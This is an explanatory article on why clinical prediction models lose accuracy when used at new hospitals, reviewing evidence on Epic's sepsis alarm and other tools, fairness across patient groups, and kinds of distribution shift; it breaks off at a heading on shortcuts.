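A model can score lower at a new hospital without having become worse at predicting risk. Suppose that a model relies heavily on age. Age helps it separate low-risk from high-risk patients at a hospital whose patients are between 20 and 90, but helps much less at a hospital where everyone is over 80, so the AUROC falls even if every predicted risk is correct. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest checking for this by building a second model from the new hospital's own data. If that model scores no better than the imported one, the patients there are harder to tell apart.

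The AUROC can also understate how much performance a model loses at a new hospital. In 2019, research teams competed to build models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that AUROCs fell only mildly at a hospital the teams had not seen, so the models could still rank patients fairly well. The organisers also used a score that rewarded warnings from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it. By that score, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

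Some complications seem harder than others to predict in new hospitals and patients. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for sudden kidney failure in intensive care, reports that AUROC usually falls by about 0.05 to 0.1. It describes this loss as common in models built at a single hospital with little variety among its patients.

### Epic's prediction tools

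Most of these intensive care scores are research projects, but the tools of Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient record software, are commercial products already in wide use. Epic builds them on data from a few hospitals, and customers can use them as they are or adapt them with local data first.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared Epic's own figures with tests that other people had published. The authors work mainly at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. They found 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites (the main text counts 40). These were the AUROCs:

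| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one study |
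| Admission from the emergency department | not given | 0.84 | one study |

Epic's tools for predicting sepsis, death within about a year and missed appointments did much worse than Epic reported. Their accuracy fell far more than the average in intensive care research. The deterioration tool did about as well as Epic reported. So did the tool for death in intensive care, in a single study of 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic. None of the five tools with more than one study exceeded 0.79, but Patel and colleagues wrongly conclude that this is true of all Epic's tools.

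They also count the readmission tool among those that fell short, which seems harsh. Its combined score includes results from a hospital in Switzerland, a group of cancer patients, and 467 people receiving antibiotics at home or in clinics, for whom the tool did no better than guessing (0.51). In the four tests on general inpatients at American hospitals, it scored between 0.71 and 0.76. Epic's figure was 0.73, so a hospital much like the ones Epic had in mind would have got roughly the accuracy Epic promised.

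In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt some newer ones to their own patients. This is a fair point about the current products, but hospitals used the first generation on real patients for years, and Epic's published figures were a poor guide to how some of those tools would perform.

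The review also gives an example of a threshold that suits one group but not another. Two research teams used the same threshold, a score of 45, to test the tool for predicting death. One studied people with metastatic cancer, 23% of whom died within the year, and the other studied people aged 65 or over in the southeastern United States, 2.7% of whom died.

| At a threshold of 45 | Metastatic cancer | Aged 65 or over |
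|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63% | 23% |
| Specificity | 70% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 22% |

With the same threshold, the tool flagged most of the cancer patients who would die but missed three-quarters of the deaths among older people in general. Yet it was better at separating patients who would die from those who would survive among the older people, with an AUROC of 0.82, than among the cancer patients, with 0.73. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have expected the tool to catch a larger share of the deaths among older people.

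### Predicting who will respond to schizophrenia drugs

Psychiatrists would like to predict which patients an antipsychotic drug will help, since more than half of those who relapse don't respond well enough. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, Science, 2024) tested whether machine learning could do this.

The data came from five international trials, all funded by the drug company Janssen. Two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled adults in their first episode, one older adults and one teenagers. All five measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. This made them far more alike than two ordinary clinics would be, so a model trained on one trial should have had a good chance of working on another.

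The researchers had 217 variables from the start of treatment for each of 1,513 patients. These included age, psychiatric history, symptoms, blood tests and which treatment the patient would receive. They fitted models to predict whether a patient would be in remission four weeks later. Their method shrinks the influence of each variable and drops many, which is meant to limit overfitting. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5.

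They then tested the models in four ways:

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

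The researchers found the same pattern when they defined recovery in other ways and when they used a different kind of model that can detect more complicated relationships. They registered their design in 2016, before they had access to the data, so they could not have picked the analysis with the most striking result.

Models scored 0.72 when tested on the same patients used to build them, 0.60 in cross-validation, which is the proper test within a trial, and 0.54 in other trials. Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 therefore appeared before any model was tested on another trial. Overfitting on this scale isn't surprising, given that the trial of older adults had 217 variables and 99 patients, 24 of whom went into remission. Chekroud and colleagues summarise the results as high accuracy within a trial and chance-level accuracy outside it, but their "high accuracy" is the 0.72, not the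 cross-validated 0.60.

The study is therefore weaker evidence that good models fail in new settings than its title suggests. These models were poor to begin with, and most of their limited predictive ability disappeared in other trials, so they would still be of little use there.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most discouraging. A model built on four trials did no better on the fifth than a model built on one, even though researchers often hope that data from several places will help a model learn what the places have in common.

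Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may differ too much from trial to trial, since "schizophrenia" covers people at very different stages of illness. The trials may have had too few patients or not recorded important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on details of each trial, such as how it recruited people. A model built on one trial can't learn the effects of these details because they are the same for everyone in it. The first explanation looks incomplete, because the models did little better even between the most similar trials. The second fits the weak results within trials, which the other two don't explain.

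Some other models for psychosis have done better. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* covers models that predict how well patients will function in daily life. Of the four studies that tested a model on outside patients, one found that accuracy fell by only 2.3% when predicting outcomes three and six years ahead. In another, balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%, a drop that nobody could have predicted from the first figure.

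### Groups of patients

An algorithm can also do well on average but badly for some patients. In a 2022 study in Science Advances, Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms for recognising skin cancer on 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, which is rare in the collections that developers use. All three algorithms had scored around 0.9 in earlier tests, but they scored below 0.7 on these photographs and did little better than guessing on dark skin.

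Skin tone explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because the algorithms also did much worse than before on light skin. The photographs were harder than a typical test set because they included many uncommon diseases, and doctors had been suspicious enough to take a biopsy in every case. But the gap between light and dark skin narrowed or vanished when the researchers trained the algorithms further on some of the new photographs, which suggests that missing training data caused much of it. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, which is a problem for developers who rely on them to label training images.

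A developer who finds such a gap can try to correct it, for example by changing the training so that error rates become similar across groups. Yang and colleagues examined such corrections in 2024, mainly with chest X-rays. According to Suleman and colleagues, Yang's team found that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, and that networks which rely on such clues do worse in new settings. Yang's team also found that a correction could make a network fair on new cases from the same source as its training data, but that the network was often no longer fair at other hospitals.

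A simplified, invented example shows how this can happen. At one hospital, most Black patients have their X-rays taken on an old machine that produces faint pictures. The network gives faint pictures lower scores, so it misses disease more often in Black patients. The developers lower the threshold for Black patients until the network misses disease equally often in both groups. A second hospital uses one modern machine for everyone, so it never had the original problem. There, the lower threshold creates a new unfairness, because it mainly produces extra false alarms among healthy Black patients.

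Yang and colleagues found that the networks that encoded the least demographic information about patients were often the fairest in new places. How little a network encodes may predict its fairness there better than its fairness at the original hospital does. But this is a tendency across many networks and may not hold for a particular one, so a hospital would still have to compare error rates between groups of its own patients.

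An algorithm's AUROC doesn't always fall when it is used on an unfamiliar group of patients. Epic built its deterioration tool before COVID-19 existed. Among the outside tests that Patel and colleagues collected, one at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.80 both for 607 patients with COVID-19 and for 21,740 other patients. Another study of COVID-19 patients found 0.79, but a third found only 0.63. In the Michigan test, 20.6% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the others, so the same alert would have indicated a very different risk of deterioration in each group.

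### Which algorithms get tested, and where?

All of these figures come from algorithms that somebody chose to test elsewhere, and most algorithms never are. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* counted 4,354 publications from 2025 that develop or test clinical prediction models, and 604 of the abstracts (13.9%) described an attempt at external validation. The count is rough because it relied on keywords. When the researchers read 90 such papers from 2021 in full, 19% only mentioned external validation as future work.

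*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Of these, 136 had no clearly identifiable test on separate data of any kind, and only 21 tested a model on patients from another place or an independent dataset.

Models without an external test may well be worse than the tested ones. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that researchers who plan an external test from the start may build more robust models. If so, the average loss of 0.037 is too low an estimate for models that were not tested.

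Selective publication probably distorts the figures as well, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Developers have little reason to publish a test that their own model failed, and Yu and colleagues list such selection as a possible limitation of their review. But journals will want to publish a hospital's discovery of a fault in a famous commercial product, which could make Epic's tools look worse than they are. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of selective publication among the intensive care studies.

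Who tests a model also matters. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* covers 103 models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy and for their children. Twelve had been externally validated, but nine of those tests used later patients from the same centre, and none of the 12 was done by independent researchers.

Researchers who do test on outside patients tend to use whatever data they can get. Two free American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appear in 70 of the 84 externally validated studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues found, and 36 studies used no other data. MIMIC holds records from a single hospital. Moving successfully between the two datasets is a real test of a model, but weak evidence that it will work in Germany, and Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that a model meant for German hospitals needs testing there. *Artificial Intelligence Models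 for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found the same two datasets in many of the external tests it covered.

In the editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue that scores without a rigorous external test are best read as upper limits. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a few models score higher in external tests, and some reviews find almost no difference. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* gives an average AUROC of 0.839 in internal tests and 0.830 in external ones. These averages come from partly different studies, 25 for internal tests and 8 for external ones, so they can't show that any particular model kept its accuracy.

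For a hospital thinking of adopting an algorithm, the spread between sites matters more than the average. In one study that Patel and colleagues include, researchers tested Epic's deterioration tool at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the hospitals. That difference of 0.13 within one organisation is more than three times the average loss that Rockenschaub and colleagues found for models used at new hospitals.

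Reviewers can express the spread as a prediction interval, the range in which a further study's result would probably fall. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combines eight studies of models that predict sepsis up to four hours ahead. The average AUROC is high, at 0.894, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.629 to 0.977, so a hospital that tried such a model on its own patients might find it nearly perfect or only somewhat better than guessing.

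## What does one widely used sepsis alarm show about moving between hospitals?

Researchers have tested two versions of Epic's sepsis alarm at many hospitals, using different definitions of sepsis and different rules about which warnings count. The main AUROCs they report range from 0.47 to 0.94, and differences between hospitals account for only part of that range.

Sepsis damages the body's organs, and about one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but doctors often can't be sure someone has sepsis while it is developing.

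Epic designed its alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, to warn doctors and nurses of sepsis sooner. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on a doctor's or nurse's screen. Epic built version 1 from the records of three healthcare organisations and released it in 2018. More than half of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's software, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the alarm by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test.

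### Version 1 at Michigan

The Michigan team checked the alarm's scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the alarm missed 1,709 of these cases, or two-thirds. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Most of the patients it correctly flagged got antibiotics in good time anyway. Only 183 did not, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

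Epic disputed the study. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said that the alarm had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives" and that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alerts. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself recommended. A low threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

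The difference in how sepsis was defined is a better explanation. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Because both the hospital and the definition changed, the study can't show how much each contributed to the fall to 0.63.

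### Antibiotic orders as an input

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, which can make a sepsis model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model picks up the order at 2:15, and the score crosses the alert threshold. At 2:55 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who checks only whether the alert came before onset will count this as a success with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

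This sequence is common. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The researchers scored version 1 three times, each time removing more of its later predictions:

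| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The alarm did no better than guessing when it could still have given clinicians new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) explains that some data in a patient's record probably reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

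Sepsis is also harder to predict early, when the record contains less information, so reliance on orders doesn't explain the whole drop. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used data such as vital signs and age. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the last two steps, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have happened even if it hadn't relied on orders.

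### Version 1 at other hospitals

The Michigan result was not a fluke. The combined AUROC of 0.65 that Patel and colleagues calculated for this model covers 922,754 cases.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The alarm flagged 7,183 of them, and 31% of the flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, compared with 12% in Michigan. But in half of the Houston cases, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, the positive predictive value was 7.6%.

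Researchers elsewhere compared version 1 of Epic's sepsis model with two simple checklists that hospitals already used. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the model missed a larger share of true cases than the checklists and warned later.

The alarm worked better in some hospitals than in others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the alarm's performance at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The alarm did worse where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several illnesses at once, and where more had cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. Because the study covered only nine hospitals and these traits tend to occur together, it can't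 show which mattered most.

### Version 2, trained at each hospital

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of a single formula, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Epic built it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection (clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics) and worsening organ function. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

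*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases at each site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
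|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients with the same definition. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate this time. But most alerts would still have been false. There would have been about three false alerts for each true one in Oregon and nearly seven at Michigan. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

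The high AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth may come partly from the mix of patients. At both sites, half the patients left within about five hours, and many of them were probably easy to rank as low-risk.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how large this effect can be. They tested version 2 in a silent run at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. In a silent run, the system scores live patients without showing clinicians the results. The AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 68% of these were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients sick enough to be admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75.

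It isn't clear how much local training helped, because all four of Wong's sites had trained the model locally. Dutta and colleagues, who had also done so, think local training may explain why their results matched Epic's. However, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86, close to the 0.89 at Mass General Brigham. So other improvements in version 2 may have mattered more.

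### Why 14 at one hospital and 37 at another?

At Emory, 60% of patients with sepsis scored 37 or higher before sepsis began, so an alarm set at 37 would catch 60% of cases. At Michigan, the alarm would have to be set at 14 to catch the same share, because the other 40% of patients with sepsis never reached 14 before it began.

Local training is probably part of the reason. Dutta and colleagues point out that the score isn't a probability, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Once each site has trained its own copy, scores of 20 at Michigan and Emory come from different models.

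The patients also differed. Wong and colleagues think version 2 detects infections that began before admission better than those that begin in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large specialist hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and sepsis tends to start later. The model's scores are also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's, and the missing cases may have included some of the most obvious ones. The study doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

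If all four health systems had used a threshold of 37, Emory would have caught 60% of its cases and Michigan would have caught fewer, probably far fewer. At a shared threshold of 14, Michigan would have caught 60% and the others would have caught more, but with many more false alerts than the table shows. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation, but Michigan would still have missed at least 40% of its cases at that score. A hospital that adopts the alarm needs to set the threshold using its own patients' scores.

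### One patient or hundreds of predictions?

Most of these figures use the highest score that each patient reached, so they measure whether the alarm ever flagged the right people. But a nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon.

At the three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for each true one when they used a threshold of 25 and counted by patient. When they instead used the recent scores at each hour to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. In a simulation with eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC was 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have been correct.

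Other researchers found smaller drops. Wong and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Tuttle's team calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This method leaves out any accuracy the model gains by giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins, which may explain part of the gap.

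### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions for the same patients against three definitions of sepsis that American hospitals and researchers use:

| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters | Median time from arrival to sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
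| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

The choice of definition changed the AUROC by 0.09, more than twice the average loss that Rockenschaub and colleagues found when researchers tested intensive care models at new hospitals. The model was trained to predict Sepsis-3, yet its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. One possible reason is that when a definition dates the onset later, more test results are available to the model by then. The AUROCs in the table rise in the same order as the onset times, but Dutta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

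An AUROC for a sepsis model therefore means little without the definition of sepsis used to calculate it. Version 1's 0.63 at Michigan and version 2's 0.94 at Mass General Brigham come from different patients and definitions as well as different models. The test by Wong and colleagues is much better evidence of improvement because it used the same patients and definition for both versions.

### Does version 2 also follow the doctors?

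Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on what clinicians have already done. Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUROCs fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on which of the four sites it came from.

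The results at Mass General Brigham are less consistent. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. They nonetheless conclude that they found no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The AUROC may have fallen because the remaining patients were sicker as a group and so harder to rank. The model's positive predictive value, averaged over different levels of sensitivity, rose from 24% to 38% in the same analysis, which suggests that sepsis was more common among those patients.

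Neither study could test the alarm on patients whose sepsis clinicians missed and never treated, who might need it most. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the researchers would have counted a correct alert for one of these patients as a false one.

Clinicians at Wong's four sites could see the alerts, which could also have distorted the results. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level, so the distortion was probably small.

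### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Duke University Hospital's alarm, Sepsis Watch, did well when it moved between hospitals. Duke used deep learning to build it for the emergency department, and a team from several professions designed the workflow around it. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the system updates each patient's risk every hour and checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis.

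Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site, and the variation between sites was about half that of Epic's version 2. This is strong evidence that a sepsis model can still distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it in a different kind of hospital.

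However, sepsis was probably easier to predict at Summa than at Duke. Duke's is a university hospital, and the nine-hospital study of Epic's alarm suggests that sepsis is easier to predict where patients are less sick. Emergency departments also see many people who plainly don't have sepsis. Epic's version 2 also did well in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, where its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.76 in intensive care. The Summa study was not fully independent, because some of the researchers who had put Sepsis Watch into use at Duke took part in it.

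Even with these AUROCs, false alerts would have been common. The positive predictive value, averaged over different levels of sensitivity, was only 18% to 25% at the four sites.

### Did patients do better?

The best evidence on Epic's alarm is a randomised trial of version 1, which ran in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the system recorded alerts for another 313 without showing them to staff. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5).

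A model with a poor record elsewhere apparently helped patients at MetroHealth. Version 1 may have suited the hospital, since a later test in an emergency department there found an AUROC of 0.77. The hospital also sent each alert automatically to a pharmacist, which may have sped up antibiotics as much as the prediction did. Other hospitals can't count on the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the alarm.

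Before-and-after studies report larger benefits, but they are easier to misread. In 2023 Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. Dutta and colleagues object that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that an alarm can lead staff to notice milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis and 20 deaths before the alarm, a death rate of 20%. Afterwards, staff also record 50 mild cases they would once have overlooked, and one of those patients dies. The death rate is now 21 in 150, or 14%, although the alarm hasn't saved anybody.

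*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids this problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. After clinicians at one health system began to see the scores, patients died in 1.21% of 14,254 encounters, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a model of earlier patients. Something other than the alarm probably accounts for much of this difference. Otherwise, the alarm would have prevented a third of all inpatient deaths, when only about a third of patients who die in hospital have sepsis. The period with the alarm also ran only from late August to late December, while the comparison period included a whole winter.

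Trials of other alarms are more encouraging. The same 2026 review reports that a machine learning alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. A larger trial, SCREEN, covered the wards of five hospitals. Groups of wards switched on their alerts at different times so that wards still waiting could serve as a comparison, as Critical Care Reviews describes. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on, and that staff were more likely to test lactate and give fluids after an alert. SCREEN's alerts came from a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, not from machine learning.

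## Why do algorithms that pass their tests fail elsewhere?

Some algorithms fail in a new place because the cases there are different. Others were never as good as their developers believed. A faulty test had overstated their performance, and this became clear only when they were used elsewhere. New training data from local patients may help when the patients differ, but it doesn't correct a faulty test.

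### Three kinds of distribution shift

The formula for a model's expected error shows what can change when the model moves:

expected error = sum over all x and y of p(x) × p(y | x) × loss(f(x), y)

Here x stands for the recorded facts of a case, y for the true outcome and f(x) for the model's prediction. The loss is the penalty for a prediction. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The term p(x) is the share of cases with the facts x, and p(y | x) is the share of those cases that have the outcome y. Their product is the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of facts and outcome occurs.

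A model stays the same when it is used in a new setting, so its expected error can change only if the distribution of inputs, p(x), or the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, p(y | x), changes. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones at the hospital that built it.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Error, younger | Error, older | Overall error |
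|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 80% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Hospital B | 40% | 60% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| Hospital C | 40% | 60% | 5% | 30% | 20% |

At Hospital B, the model performs as well as before on each kind of patient, but more of the patients are old. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) doesn't. Hospital C has the same mix of patients as B, but something about its older patients is different, perhaps a new treatment, so the same recorded facts no longer imply the same risk. This change in p(y | x) is often called concept shift.

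Covariate shift has many causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night. It also lists blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and software that supplies a temperature in Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit.

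Covariate shift harms a model only if the model has the wrong risk for some kinds of case. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, most models are approximations that fit best where the training data were plentiful. For example, a straight line can closely follow a short stretch of a curve but be far off further along.

In a third kind of shift, the base rate changes. The joint distribution can also be written as p(y) × p(x | y), where p(y) is the base rate and p(x | y) describes what ill and healthy people look like. If illness becomes rarer but ill and healthy people look the same as before, only p(y) changes. The risk for any given set of facts then falls too, so a model can predict risks that are too high in a place where the disease is rarer than in its training data.

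### Which shifts can be repaired without new outcomes?

A hospital often has thousands of records of its own patients but doesn't yet know how their illnesses turned out. Those records may be enough to correct a model developed elsewhere, depending on which type of shift has occurred.

Developers can correct for covariate shift by reweighting the original data. Each case gets a weight equal to the frequency of such cases at the new hospital divided by their frequency at the old one. At Hospital B, older patients get a weight of 60 ÷ 20 = 3 and younger ones 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. The weighted error on the original data is 14%, the correct figure for Hospital B, although nobody there has recorded an outcome. Developers can also refit the model with these weights so that errors on older patients count more.

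Reweighting works only if p(y | x) is the same in both places. At Hospital C, it would also give an estimated error of 14%, when the true error is 20%. It can't help with types of patients the original hospital never treated, and according to the Carnegie Mellon notes, a few unusual cases can end up with most of the weight.

A change in the base rate is easier to correct, provided that ill people look the same in both places and healthy people do too. The corrected odds are the predicted odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old ones. For example, suppose a model built where 20% of patients are ill predicts a risk of 50% for a patient at a hospital where only 4% are ill. The base-rate odds there are six times lower, so the patient's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:6, a risk of about 14%.

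The new hospital can estimate its base rate from the alerts alone. The test in the first section, with 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity, flags a fraction 0.97 × b + 0.04 × (1 − b) of the people tested, where b is the base rate. If it flags 7.72% of them, b is 4%. This estimate will be wrong if the disease is milder where it is rarer, because the test's sensitivity is then lower.

If the relation between facts and outcomes has changed in an unknown way, nothing can replace data on new outcomes. The Carnegie Mellon notes cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated how common influenza was from people's web searches. It stopped working when the link between searches and illness changed.

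Records without outcomes can show that the patients are different, but they can't show that p(y | x) has stayed the same. The repairs that need no new outcomes assume that it has, and testing that assumption requires new outcomes.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and for 61% in Maryland. They set out three possible reasons, each with its own remedy:

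- Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. Developers can then reweight the West Virginia data.
- People with the same recorded traits may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Developers then need outcomes from Maryland, or an extra variable that accounts for the difference.
- Maryland may have kinds of people who are rare or absent in West Virginia. A survey of those groups would fill the gap.

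### Shortcuts

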